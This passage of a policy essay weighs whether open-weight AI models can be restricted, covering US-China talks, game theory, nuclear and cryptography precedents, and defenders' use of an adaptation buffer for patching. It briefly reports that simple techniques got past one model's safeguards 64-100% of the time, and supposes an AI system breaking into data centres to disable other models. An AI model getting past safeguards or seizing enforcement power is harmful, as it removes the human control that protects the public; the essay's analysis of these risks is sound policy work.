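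Size is also a poor measure of danger. The limit would not cover GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, even if it matches much larger models. The clause about world-leading abilities might cover a model like that, but only if it were among the best. A dangerous ability stops being world-leading once better models exist, even though it is just as dangerous as before, so this clause has the same weakness as DeepSeek's upper boundary.

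The public consultation closed on 15 November and the final rules are still to come. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column by Catherine Thorbecke, argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models but isn't doing so now. The column also notes that many start-ups and research institutions worldwide now depend on these models. That dependence gives China influence that it would lose by closing its models, and leaves foreign governments with reasons both for and against asking China to close them.

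Chinese researchers and companies also think that open models need safeguards. Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote the red lines that DeepSeek adopted, and Z.ai helped write a framework that recommends stricter trigger levels for open-weight models. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent recently announced steps to reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models because of the risks of open release. These companies acted without an American promise to do the same, although pressure from Beijing may partly explain why.

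### What Washington wants

The American position is also unsettled. In July 2026 an industry letter defended open-weight models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that safety testing would have to be global. A test required only of American developers would delay their models and leave users free to download an untested foreign one. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open ones, so it would gain from a global testing rule, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

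The federal government has reportedly left open-weight models out of its review of advanced models. If so, the review covers hosted models, which their developers can withdraw the same day, but omits the ones that nobody can recall after release. The exclusion also gives companies that want to avoid the review a reason to publish their models' weights, which is the riskier choice.

Amodei also argues that a closed foreign model may be more dangerous than an open one. An open-weight model is more likely to let a dangerous result reach criminals and small groups, but a closed one could give a hostile government an ability that nobody else has, and outsiders would find it much harder to learn what it can do. American and British officials could test Kimi K3 themselves. If China kept its next model inside the country, they would know less about it, and defenders elsewhere couldn't use it to look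 for weaknesses in their own systems.

A government that fears a rival state has a reason to prefer that the rival publish its models, while one that fears terrorists has a reason to want those models closed. The United States fears both, which may help explain why its policy on Chinese open-weight models is hard to define.

### What the talks have produced

Neither the US nor China can restrict the other's models, so they would have to negotiate any shared restriction. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September 2026. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that the two sides agreed to continue talks on AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Lim and Kok also describe mistrust and accusations of AI theft as obstacles.

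Xi visited Washington later that week. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the countries had agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails for fear of losing America's lead.

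Bessent described the plans for November in a speech on the 10th. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the dialogue in Shenzhen would include sharing methods for testing models as well as the alert channel. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements didn't say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It isn't clear what the Shenzhen meeting achieved.

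An alert channel could let the other country start repairing its systems sooner after a dangerous result escapes, but it doesn't prevent the escape. Shared testing methods may be more useful for containment, since two governments can't agree to keep a dangerous ability out of published models unless they measure it the same way. But nothing announced so far limits what either country's companies may publish.

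### Would either side restrict if the other did?

In an *assurance game*, each party prefers to restrict as long as it is confident that the others will too. Inspections or a reliable promise can remove the doubt that keeps them from restricting. In a *holdout game*, a party does best by staying unrestricted while everyone else restricts, so assuring it that the others will restrict makes holding out more attractive.

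Let b be what containment is worth to one party, c the cost of restricting its own models, and g the extra profit or influence it would gain as the only source of an unrestricted one. If everyone else restricts, this party gets b − c by joining them and g by holding out. It therefore joins only if

b > c + g.

Suppose c is 2 and g is 3. A party that values containment at 10 gets 8 by restricting and 3 by holding out, so it will restrict if it is assured that the others will too. A party that values containment at 4 gets 2 by restricting and 3 by holding out, so it will hold out even if it trusts the others completely. If someone else will leave a capable model open anyway, either party loses 2 by restricting and gains nothing.

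A company is likely to be in the second position. It collects all the profit from being the only open supplier but suffers only a tiny part of the harm from an attack on a country's hospitals or power grid. The profit also grows as other companies restrict their models, because their customers have fewer alternatives. So promises between companies are unlikely to be enough. DeepSeek and Z.ai have voluntarily shown some restraint, so g isn't the only factor, but a two-week delay costs far less than giving up a release.

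A government counts the harm to the whole country, so its b is much larger. Washington and Beijing probably face something close to an assurance game over dangers that threaten both countries about equally, such as a new pandemic or self-spreading malware. Both have cited cyberattacks as a reason to control models. An agreement not to publish the most dangerous weights would also let each government keep closed models with the abilities it wants for itself.

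The game could be different for other dangers. A new way to break a cipher might do much more damage to the country that relies more on that cipher. A government might accept some risk at home in exchange for the influence that open models bring abroad, or it might doubt that the danger is real. American officials who want to keep a lead and Chinese officials who see open models as an answer to chip controls both have a fairly large g.

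Trust is low even where the two governments' interests match. There are the accusations of theft, and China Daily's *China opposes US restrictions on DeepSeek* (2026) records a Chinese objection to American measures in October, a few weeks after the summit. An agreement on publication would be easier to monitor than one on training, because anyone with an internet connection could see a violation and no inspectors would be needed. But the other side would discover the violation only after the weights were out, when retaliation could punish it but not reverse it. Each government would therefore need to see a licence requirement or something similar working in the other country beforehand, and China's draft export controls could become one.

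An agreement between the United States and China would also make it more profitable for other countries to hold out. If American and Chinese companies stopped publishing their strongest models, a developer in a third country could become the main supplier to users who want a strong published model. Its models would probably be some months behind the unpublished American and Chinese ones, but its government would still have to decide whether to give up the leading position that the agreement had created.

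## Whether every capable model could be restricted

An agreement between the United States and China would leave every other country free to publish models, so a universal restriction would have to bind those countries too. According to Premise 4, no enforcement can cover every capable model indefinitely. Many people go further and call a universal restriction impossible, which can mean at least four things. Evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

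### Four claims about impossibility

Restricting every capable model could be technically impossible, because inspectors would miss some even if every government helped them. It could be technically possible but fail politically, because governments won't agree to it or won't keep to it. It could be possible only for a time. Or it could be possible but not worth the money spent or the liberty and science lost.

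| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Technically impossible | Capable models that run on hardware inspectors can't find | Searches that reliably find clusters of the relevant size |
| Politically out of reach | Governments that refuse even though they accept the danger | A comparable treaty that rivals signed and kept |
| Possible only for a time | A cost of building capable models that keeps falling | A floor below which the cost stops falling |
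| Not worth the price | Losses greater than the harm prevented | A danger severe enough to justify the losses |

Part of the technical claim is already true, because nobody can restrict the open-weight models that people have downloaded. For results those models can't produce, the answer depends on how many chips it takes to build a model that can. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find large clusters but to struggle to find those with fewer than 100 chips. A restriction may therefore be technically possible while a capable model takes thousands of chips to build, provided nobody publishes or steals one. It may stop being possible once a few dozen chips are enough.

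The political claim is harder to test, because governments sometimes change their minds within weeks of a disaster. The claim about the drawbacks of restriction also depends on values. Two people can agree on how much surveillance a restriction needs and how many deaths it would prevent, and still disagree about whether to impose it.

Premise 4 contains the word "indefinitely", so it can be true even if governments could restrict every capable model for the next ten years. Governments can often prolong a restriction by searching more places and watching more people, so how long it lasts depends partly on how much of this they are willing to do.

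### The case that governments could do it

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out a prominent plan for keeping dangerous AI from people who would misuse it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published. Under the plan's *nonproliferation* proposal, governments would track advanced chips, developers would guard the weights of models that people could misuse, and technical safeguards would make those models less likely to help with an attack. The plan also rules out publishing the weights of a model with an expert virologist's skills.

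Rivals could join the plan without trusting each other about everything. The United States and China compete over AI, but a terrorist group with a new virus would threaten them both. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Nunn-Lugar programme, under which the United States paid to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union so that they wouldn't reach anyone else. Only about half a dozen companies publish weights near the frontier, so banning such releases would at first mean persuading or compelling very few people.

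The main precedent is nuclear weapons. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), more than seventy years after Hiroshima, Bostrom counted nine states with nuclear weapons and knew of no group outside a government that had ever had one. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without the weapons promised not to develop them, nuclear states promised eventual disarmament, and all of them gained access to peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty has 190 parties, according to *Restricting Dangerous Research*, a historical review posted on the forum LessWrong. An AI treaty could similarly give countries access to the best hosted models if they give up open-weight releases.

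This record is good evidence that rivals can cooperate for decades to deny a weapon to others. It is weaker evidence that every capable model could be restricted, because nuclear arms control could succeed without being universal. The number of nuclear states rose from one to nine. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea withdrew in 2003. The treaty can still reasonably be called a success, since a ninth nuclear state adds danger without giving everybody the bomb. But if one of nine holders of a capable model publishes a dangerous result, everybody has that result.

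The nuclear controls that worked best also applied to materials. In 1979, a court ordered *The Progressive* not to print its article on the hydrogen bomb. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the order ended after a newspaper published similar information. A single other source had made the order pointless. Yet no terrorist group is known to have built a hydrogen bomb, in large part because plutonium and enriched uranium are scarce.

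*Restricting Dangerous Research* identifies three things that made nuclear secrecy easier. Outsiders would have needed years of experiments to replace some designs and measurements. Censors could recognize sensitive facts, such as the exact critical mass of plutonium. And mines, reactors and enrichment plants were hard to hide. Large training clusters are also fairly hard to hide, but the other two conditions apply much less to AI. Researchers carry ideas between companies, and the same model can be harmless or dangerous depending on who uses it.

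Governments would also have to move faster than they did on nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came 19 years after that. A treaty banning all nuclear test explosions, signed in 1996, still hadn't taken effect in 2025 because most nuclear powers had not ratified it. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by three to ten months.

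The Biological Weapons Convention is a closer parallel for work that people can do in an ordinary building. It has 189 parties but no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly ran a weapons programme for two decades, with tens of thousands of staff at dozens of sites. Hiding a small team that uses one AI model would be far easier. A treaty on models would therefore need good inspections from the start.

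### What complete prevention might require

Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. In his thought experiment, the physicist Leo Szilard realizes in 1933 that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery can set off a nuclear explosion. Szilard wants to keep this secret, but he can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling some of them why, which spreads the idea. If the American government then banned nuclear physics, the expelled students would try to guess the secret, and some would guess correctly. Scientists abroad would discover it independently. The government could instead try to confiscate all glass or all batteries, but they are everywhere.

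This leads to Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis*, which is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true.

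Bostrom calls censorship "at best a stopgap measure" for an invention like the easy bomb, because other people can rediscover the secret. Full protection would require both policing that stops almost every attempt and a global authority that can overrule any state unwilling to police its own people. As an extreme example of such policing, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI software classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers follow up anything suspicious. Bostrom estimates that monitoring the whole world this way would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

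The greater danger is to liberty. Bostrom warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views. A world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way. Building the system, even just to keep it on standby, would create the means for what Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism". Requiring several independent bodies to approve each use might reduce that risk, but it is unknown whether this would work in practice. Bostrom does not conclude whether the protection is worth the danger.

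The Panopticon polices what people do, so it could catch an attacker whether the plans came from a model, a library or a friend. A state with that much surveillance would have less need to restrict models. A restriction on models alone could start with much less surveillance, because inspectors could concentrate on chips and data centres. It would come to resemble the Panopticon only when a capable model could run on home computers. The authorities would then need to know what those computers were doing, which they could learn by watching users' screens.

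Many dangers wouldn't require policing on that scale, which makes sense only if one person or a small group could cause mass destruction with common materials. If the work requires something scarce, governments can guard that instead. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that customers wouldn't buy their own synthesis machines. This is structured access applied to laboratory equipment, and it would still help after a dangerous result had leaked.

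### Enforcement by a single power

The global authority could be a single country. Bostrom notes that, in theory, one superpower could become dominant enough to impose a rescue scheme on everyone else in an emergency. The leading state might use its most capable AI system to find unregistered data centres, break into them and disable any unrestricted models. A more extreme version would leave enforcement to the AI system itself, which could inspect far more computers than a human agency.

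A dominant enforcer would remove some of the problems that make treaties fail. No country could gain by holding out, because the enforcer would stop it. There would also be fewer holders who might leak. If each holder has a 0.1% yearly risk of leaking, the survival formula gives about a 90% chance of a century without a leak for one holder and about 37% for ten.

But someone would first have to become that dominant. Hendrycks and colleagues argue against a national project to build superintelligence first and gain a monopoly, because rivals would probably sabotage it rather than accept permanent inferiority. They call this standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction*, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If they are right, a state that tried to become the world's enforcer could provoke a war before it could enforce any restrictions. It might avoid this by advancing too quickly for its rivals to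 react, but rivals who suspected such an advance would have a strong reason to act early.

The enforcer would probably also need an unrestricted model to find and disable the others, so the restriction wouldn't be universal. Containment would depend on the enforcer never using its dangerous knowledge to do harm, and no other state would be strong enough to stop it if it did. If an AI system did the enforcing, everyone would depend on its designers' intentions and on whether the system followed them.

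Defenders of a single enforcer can reply that leaving dangerous models unrestricted may be worse. Bostrom similarly argues that a careful surveillance project started in calm times might prevent a more reckless one started in a crisis. The enforcer's power could also be divided, for example by requiring several governments to approve each intervention. This would be safer, but governments would again have to agree, which a single enforcer was supposed to make unnecessary.

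### The price of keeping a restriction going

Toner compares the problem to a bomb that needs less uranium every year. As the price falls over time, the authorities have to watch more people and still miss more of them. Toner observes that a task that needed a world-class cluster can often be done on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

This argument would be weaker if the number of chips needed to train a capable model eventually stopped falling. If training one always took at least 1,000 chips, inspectors might be able to keep track of everyone doing it. Nobody knows whether such a minimum exists for any dangerous ability, and past declines give little reason to expect the number to stop falling soon. A minimum would also not stop people from using a finished model that somebody had published.

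Toner reads Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting to indefinitely prevent dangerous abilities from spreading. But Hendrycks and colleagues call nonproliferation "not a permanent solution", so the two sides disagree less than they appear to. Toner accepts limited efforts to delay the spread, and finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by only a year or two. Toner also concedes that if AI advances very fast, society may not adapt in time. The dispute is therefore largely about how much liberty to give up, and how much effort to make, to delay the spread.

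Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, focus on the drawbacks of restriction in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They consider a government measure more *extraordinary* the more it acts on predicted harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for it, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. A ban on capable open-weight models would burden developers and honest users because of what a few criminals might do. If a president imposed the ban by decree before any attack, it would have all three features.

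Nuclear nonproliferation took an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even with a physical bottleneck in enriched uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan see no such bottleneck in AI, and expect a government determined to stop AI from spreading to keep demanding more power. It might first restrict open-weight models, then remote access, and finally what researchers may publish. Other dual-use technologies will follow AI, and each could bring demands for similar powers.

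Kapoor and Narayanan are right about copying a published model, but they understate the bottleneck in training, since so few factories make the chips. Their warning about expanding powers is harder to dismiss, because Scher and colleagues set out to limit large training runs and found that they also had to limit research. Kapoor and Narayanan ask advocates of restriction to say in advance where they would stop, which seems fair.

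Strict enforcement can also drive people to the models it can't reach. Lawfare reports that the American order shutting down Fable 5 reduced trust in the United States abroad, even after the government reversed the order. Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate".

Whether any of these drawbacks is too great depends on the danger. Bostrom presumes that even people who deeply distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region. On Bostrom's figures, a disaster that halved world output for ten years would lose five years' output, so a system that costs 1% of output a year would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly risk of such a disaster by 0.2 percentage points. But nobody can estimate the risk that precisely,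 and the calculation leaves out the deaths and the lost liberty, which are what people mainly disagree about.

### The controls on cryptography

The United States spent about fifty years trying to limit the spread of cryptography. It faced academic researchers, commercial demand and foreign competitors, as any government restricting AI would. In 1954 it placed cryptography in the same legal category as tanks and missiles, so exporters needed a licence.

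The NSA's attempt to control research failed early. In the late 1970s an NSA employee warned a professional society that a talk by Stanford researchers, related to public-key cryptography, might violate export law. The researchers consulted the university's lawyers and gave the talk anyway. The NSA then hoped that an academic study group would recommend legal limits on research, but the group proposed only that authors submit their papers voluntarily. The National Research Council found that the agency had requested few changes under this arrangement. Diffie and Susan Landau later reviewed the controls in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000) and called the attempt to control research "a dramatic failure".

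Controlling products worked much better. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, so it needed products it could export. Making a second, more secure version for Americans was expensive, and foreign customers could see that theirs was less secure. So companies tended to sell products with weak security everywhere. The export rules limited encryption inside the United States too, although Congress never passed a law against using it there.

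Cheap computing weakened these controls in two ways. Ordinary computers could run strong encryption, which by the late 1990s seemed to cost no more than the weak kind. They could also break the encryption that the government allowed. In 1992 the government agreed to make exports easier for products with keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could try all of the roughly trillion possible 40-bit keys in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key would have taken the same computer more than 5,000 years. By the time the government relaxed its rules for 56-bit keys in 1998, computers were faster and customers wanted 128 bits.

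Diffie and Landau give several other reasons for the collapse. Online commerce created a demand for encryption that the government couldn't ignore. Programmers around the world shared their source code, so there was often no manufacturer to hold responsible. One of them, Philip Zimmermann, wrote an email encryption program called PGP, and a federal grand jury investigated for more than a year before dropping the case. MIT Press printed the program's code as a book, in a typeface that a computer could easily scan, and the government didn't challenge it. European and Asian companies were willing to sell what American companies couldn't.

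In 1993 the government also proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which offered strong encryption but let officials recover the key. Nearly all the written comments from the public opposed it, and few people bought it. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes how the government then retreated. In September 1999 the government announced that companies could export encryption of any strength to most customers after a technical review, and it issued the new rules in January 2000.

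Diffie and Landau conclude that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. This supports the view that governments can control a technology for a time, but forty years is probably too optimistic for AI. Governments and armies were almost the only customers for cryptography for most of that period, whereas AI models already have a mass market.

The policy could also survive a leak. American eavesdroppers wanted most of the world's messages to stay readable, and one person with a strong cipher made little difference. They feared widespread encryption, even if it was weak, because they would have had trouble choosing which messages to record. So the policy followed something like the sum rule, in which every unencrypted message helped. By the weakest-link rule, control of public-key cryptography failed in 1976, when Diffie and Hellman published their work on it.

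In other respects, the comparison makes AI look harder to control than it is. Zimmermann's program fitted in a book and ran on a home computer, while training a leading model takes a data centre. Encryption also protects the people who use it, and the National Research Council's committee concluded in 1996 that the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages. Hardly anyone would say that about instructions for a new pathogen, but many people would say it about a general-purpose model that could work out those instructions, and they would resist restrictions on it.

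Governments also had conflicting interests in cryptography. The United States wanted to read other countries' messages. When Europeans learned about ECHELON, a US-dominated eavesdropping network, they had good reason to want strong encryption, and the European Union soon dropped its export controls among its members and close partners. A weapon in terrorists' hands would threaten most governments, so a restriction aimed at that danger is more likely to keep their support.

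The courts are harder to predict. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish encryption code and won twice. *Restricting Dangerous Research* treats this as an important precedent for AI. But the appeals court withdrew its opinion for a rehearing that never took place, which weakens the precedent. It also isn't clear that model weights would receive the same protection as code that people can read.

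Even the attacks of 11 September 2001 didn't bring back the controls on encryption. A few weeks later, Senator Judd Gregg called for new limits. Neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress supported him, and he dropped the idea. But there was no evidence that encryption had helped the attackers, and a disaster that investigators could trace to an AI model might produce a different response.

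### Models not yet built

A permanent restriction has to cover future models too, and nobody can be sure how developers will build them. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that a single breakthrough that makes training cheaper could destabilize a system that relies on nonproliferation. The damage would be worse if people had trusted the restriction and neglected other defences.

The restriction also has to survive changes of government. In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's order on reporting large training runs, little more than a year after it was issued. In 2014 the American government paused funding for experiments that could make certain viruses more dangerous, then lifted the pause in 2017. Changes of policy are even harder to manage between countries. Bostrom observes that by the time one reluctant nation is ready to join an agreement, another may have changed its mind.

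Suppose a restriction depends on just two governments, each with a 3% chance of abandoning it in any year. The chance that both maintain it without a break for twenty years is about 30%. A later government could restore the restriction, but it couldn't recall weights published in the meantime. A country can suspend most laws for a year and then bring them back with much the same effect, but a year without this restriction could end containment permanently. Permanent rule by one enforcer might prevent interruptions, but only by taking away everyone else's power to end the restriction, even if it turned out to be a mistake.

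Some dangerous results need to be contained only until people find an affordable way to prevent unacceptable damage, which is when a vulnerability closes in Bostrom's terms. If no defence is possible, the restriction would have to be permanent, and the history of nuclear, biological and cryptographic controls gives little reason to think that governments could maintain it without a break.

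## What an incomplete restriction achieves

If some capable models stay unrestricted, a dangerous result will probably get out, but how long that takes matters a great deal to someone who has to repair software or stock a hospital before an attack. In the weakest-link argument, containment either holds or fails, so a secret that gets out after three years counts as a failure just as one that gets out after 63 days does.

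### What the extra time is worth

Toner uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the time between a dangerous capability first appearing in the leading models and becoming widely available. During the buffer, people know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. They could warn the operators of power grids, build security tools with the best models, or plan how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack, and much of this work doesn't require AI.

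Governments and companies can lengthen the time defenders have between recognizing a danger and the wide release of the models that pose it. They can delay wide release, for example by keeping the newest models private for a while, or they can recognize the danger sooner, for example by running trials that measure how much a model helps beginners. Recognizing the danger three months earlier gives defenders as much extra time as delaying release by three months, without restricting anyone.

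What a delay achieves depends on how people use it. Suppose that once a result is out, the chance of a serious attack is 5% a year, and that a defence which takes a year to build would cut it to 0.5%. The chance of at least one attack in the next thirty years is then:

| | Result escapes now | Result escapes in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds the defence | 79% | 77% |
| Work on the defence starts now | 18% | 14% |

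A year's delay lowers the risk by about one percentage point if nobody uses the time, and by about four if defenders use it to build a defence. Most of the four-point reduction comes from the defence, which is worth building even if the dangerous result has already leaked.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes how an AI capability leads to harm. Somebody develops the capability, it spreads to users, and one of them uses it dangerously, causing initial harm that then leads to wider damage. Restricting models affects development and spread, while *adaptation* takes the spread as given and covers everything after it.

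Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into three kinds. They illustrate all three with the examples of a criminal who uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into revealing secrets, and terrorists who use AI to attack critical infrastructure.

| Kind | What it does | Against the emails | Against the infrastructure attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Makes harmful use harder or more costly | Hide staff contact details | Agree with other countries on bringing attackers to justice |
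| Defence | Makes harmful use less likely to succeed | Train staff, and require a colleague's approval to open sensitive files | Share warnings, and use AI to protect networks |
| Remedy | Limits the damage after an attack succeeds | Plant false documents among the real ones | Keep spare capacity and plans for rapid repair |

They offer these as illustrations and don't claim that any particular measure would work. Unlike restriction, several of the measures would benefit a company or country that adopted them even if nobody else did. For example, a hospital with good backups can recover from an attack whichever model the attackers used.

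Supporters and opponents of open-weight models can also agree on adaptation. A society that can cope better with misuse has less reason to restrict models that are mostly useful.

### Software flaws found and fixed

The adaptation buffer should work well for software, because once somebody has written a repair, everyone can copy it for free. Anthropic tried to use the time this way in April 2026, when it released Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. The head start lasted about five months, until anyone could download GLM-5.3. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

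The defenders found far more flaws than they could repair. By 2 November Anthropic had counted 37,966 findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes an analysis of Anthropic's public ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. The ledger listed 7,349 of the findings, and 5,276 remained after Garrity removed duplicates and withdrawn reports. Anthropic had marked only 217 of these as fixed and had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers without recording a repair.

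The true number of repairs is probably higher. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noted in September that the ledger listed 202 fixes while Anthropic's own dashboard listed 421. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gave the newest figure on 30 November: 629 confirmed repairs among 5,087 vulnerabilities. If the 421 and the 629 come from the same count, maintainers made about 200 repairs in just under three months. At that rate, they would need almost five years to repair the rest.

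These figures cover only open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and repair flaws in their own products without this appearing in the ledger. Big companies seem to have moved faster. Anthropic reported in May that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic has an interest in presenting its programme as a success, but customers can check how many patches a release contains.

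The delay in fixing open-source software comes mostly from human checking. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. The new service sends findings straight to maintainers who ask for them, so they get reports sooner but have to do the checking themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports and examined 34. Poireault reports that 19 of those weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as critical or high in severity, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

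A longer buffer would therefore help these projects only if they also had more people or better tools to check reports and write repairs. Otherwise, finding flaws faster would just lengthen the queue. Users then have to install each repair. Poireault's magazine reported in October that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to the credit-rating company Moody's.

Meanwhile, other people find the same flaws. The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Some may be Anthropic's own repeats, but Garrity had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to find and fix it first. That helps when a maintainer finds the flaw, but an attacker with a similar model could find it too.

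Someone who finds a software flaw usually tells the maintainer privately, waits for a set period and then publishes the details. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts that period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and to 45 for others, starting in January 2027. The company no longer expects a flaw to stay private for months because, it says, if one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

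The new deadline is too short for some repairs. Anthropic accepts that flaws in critical infrastructure, or in a technical standard that many products share, can't always be fixed in 30 or 45 days. It promises to agree a timetable with the vendor for these, but an attacker who rediscovers the flaw could exploit it before the vendor fixes it. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 gave defenders even less time, and Axios reports that the company spent those weeks testing and strengthening its own safety controls.

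So far attackers have made little visible use of the flaws that Anthropic found. By November VulnCheck had traced the discovery of 442 officially catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic, and it knew of only two that attackers had exploited. Defenders may have fixed the important ones first, or attackers may have had easier ways in. But in late October so many critical flaws came to light in widely used software that people began to speak of "Black October". This led Nathan Lambert, a supporter of open models, to publicly reconsider his position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He expects the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off, but sees the heavy workload of emergency responders as a sign that the system is working. Closed models can find flaws too, so Black October doesn't show how much open release added to the danger.

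### Who gains more from wide access

The July 2026 industry letter defending open-weight models asserted that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai made a similar case for GLM-5.3, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, rather than a few closed-model companies controlling them.

This argument is fairly strong for software. Overworked maintainers are the bottleneck, and a model they can run themselves could help them check reports and write repairs. Even Fasano and colleagues, who criticize GLM-5.3's safeguards, accept that the model's abilities can also benefit defenders. But an attacker may need only one unrepaired flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them.

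Some people think defenders will stay ahead anyway, because they can use the best closed models against attackers who have older ones. Toner expects this to work to some extent in some cases. A better model can find a weakness sooner, but a water company may still not replace its old control system.

Biology may favour attackers more. In a July post on Anthropic's website replying to the letter, Dario Amodei worried that capable models might let people quickly turn viruses into weapons with widely available materials, while defence would be "a multi-year operational task in the best case". His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines. After designing a vaccine, people still have to test it on volunteers, manufacture it and get it to the public.

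Supporters of open models can reply that thousands of laboratories would have better tools for designing treatments and spotting outbreaks. Those tools would help, but design is only part of the work. Vaccines, for example, also need factories. A software fix, by contrast, is itself text, so a model can do more of the work. Amodei, whose worry is still a prediction, wants rigorous testing before release to settle the question.

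An open-weight lag of three to ten months is long enough to stockpile masks but too short to develop and distribute a new vaccine. Some defences work against many diseases, so people can start on them before they know which one to expect. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, and developing a universal flu vaccine and antiviral drugs that work on many viruses. On this view, the buffer for known diseases had already begun when OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

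### Why knowledge alone is often not enough

To carry out a physical attack, a group usually needs knowledge, materials, skill and equipment, and the attack fails if any one of them is missing. So the weakest-link rule, which makes containment fail if any one holder leaks, also works against attackers.

Let k, m, s and e be the chances that a group manages each of the four. If they are independent, its chance of success is

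k × m × s × e.

The figures below are invented. They compare one group's chance with the chance that at least one of 100 such groups succeeds.

| Situation | Knowledge | Materials | Skill | Equipment | One group | At least one of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result is mostly contained | 5% | 30% | 20% | 50% | 0.15% | 14% |
| The result is public | 100% | 30% | 20% | 50% | 3% | 95% |
| Public, with strict control of materials | 100% | 3% | 20% | 50% | 0.3% | 26% |
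| The same, but AI doubles the groups' skill | 100% | 3% | 40% | 50% | 0.6% | 45% |

When the knowledge becomes public, each group becomes twenty times as likely to succeed, but strict control of materials then removes most of that increase. The last row shows a limit of this approach. A model that explains a method can also coach people through it, so the spread of capable models may weaken two barriers at once.

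The four chances are rarely independent. A rich and well-organized group probably has good equipment, skilled people and a way to get materials, so multiplying the averages would understate the danger it poses. Extra barriers stop amateurs much more reliably than they stop such a group.

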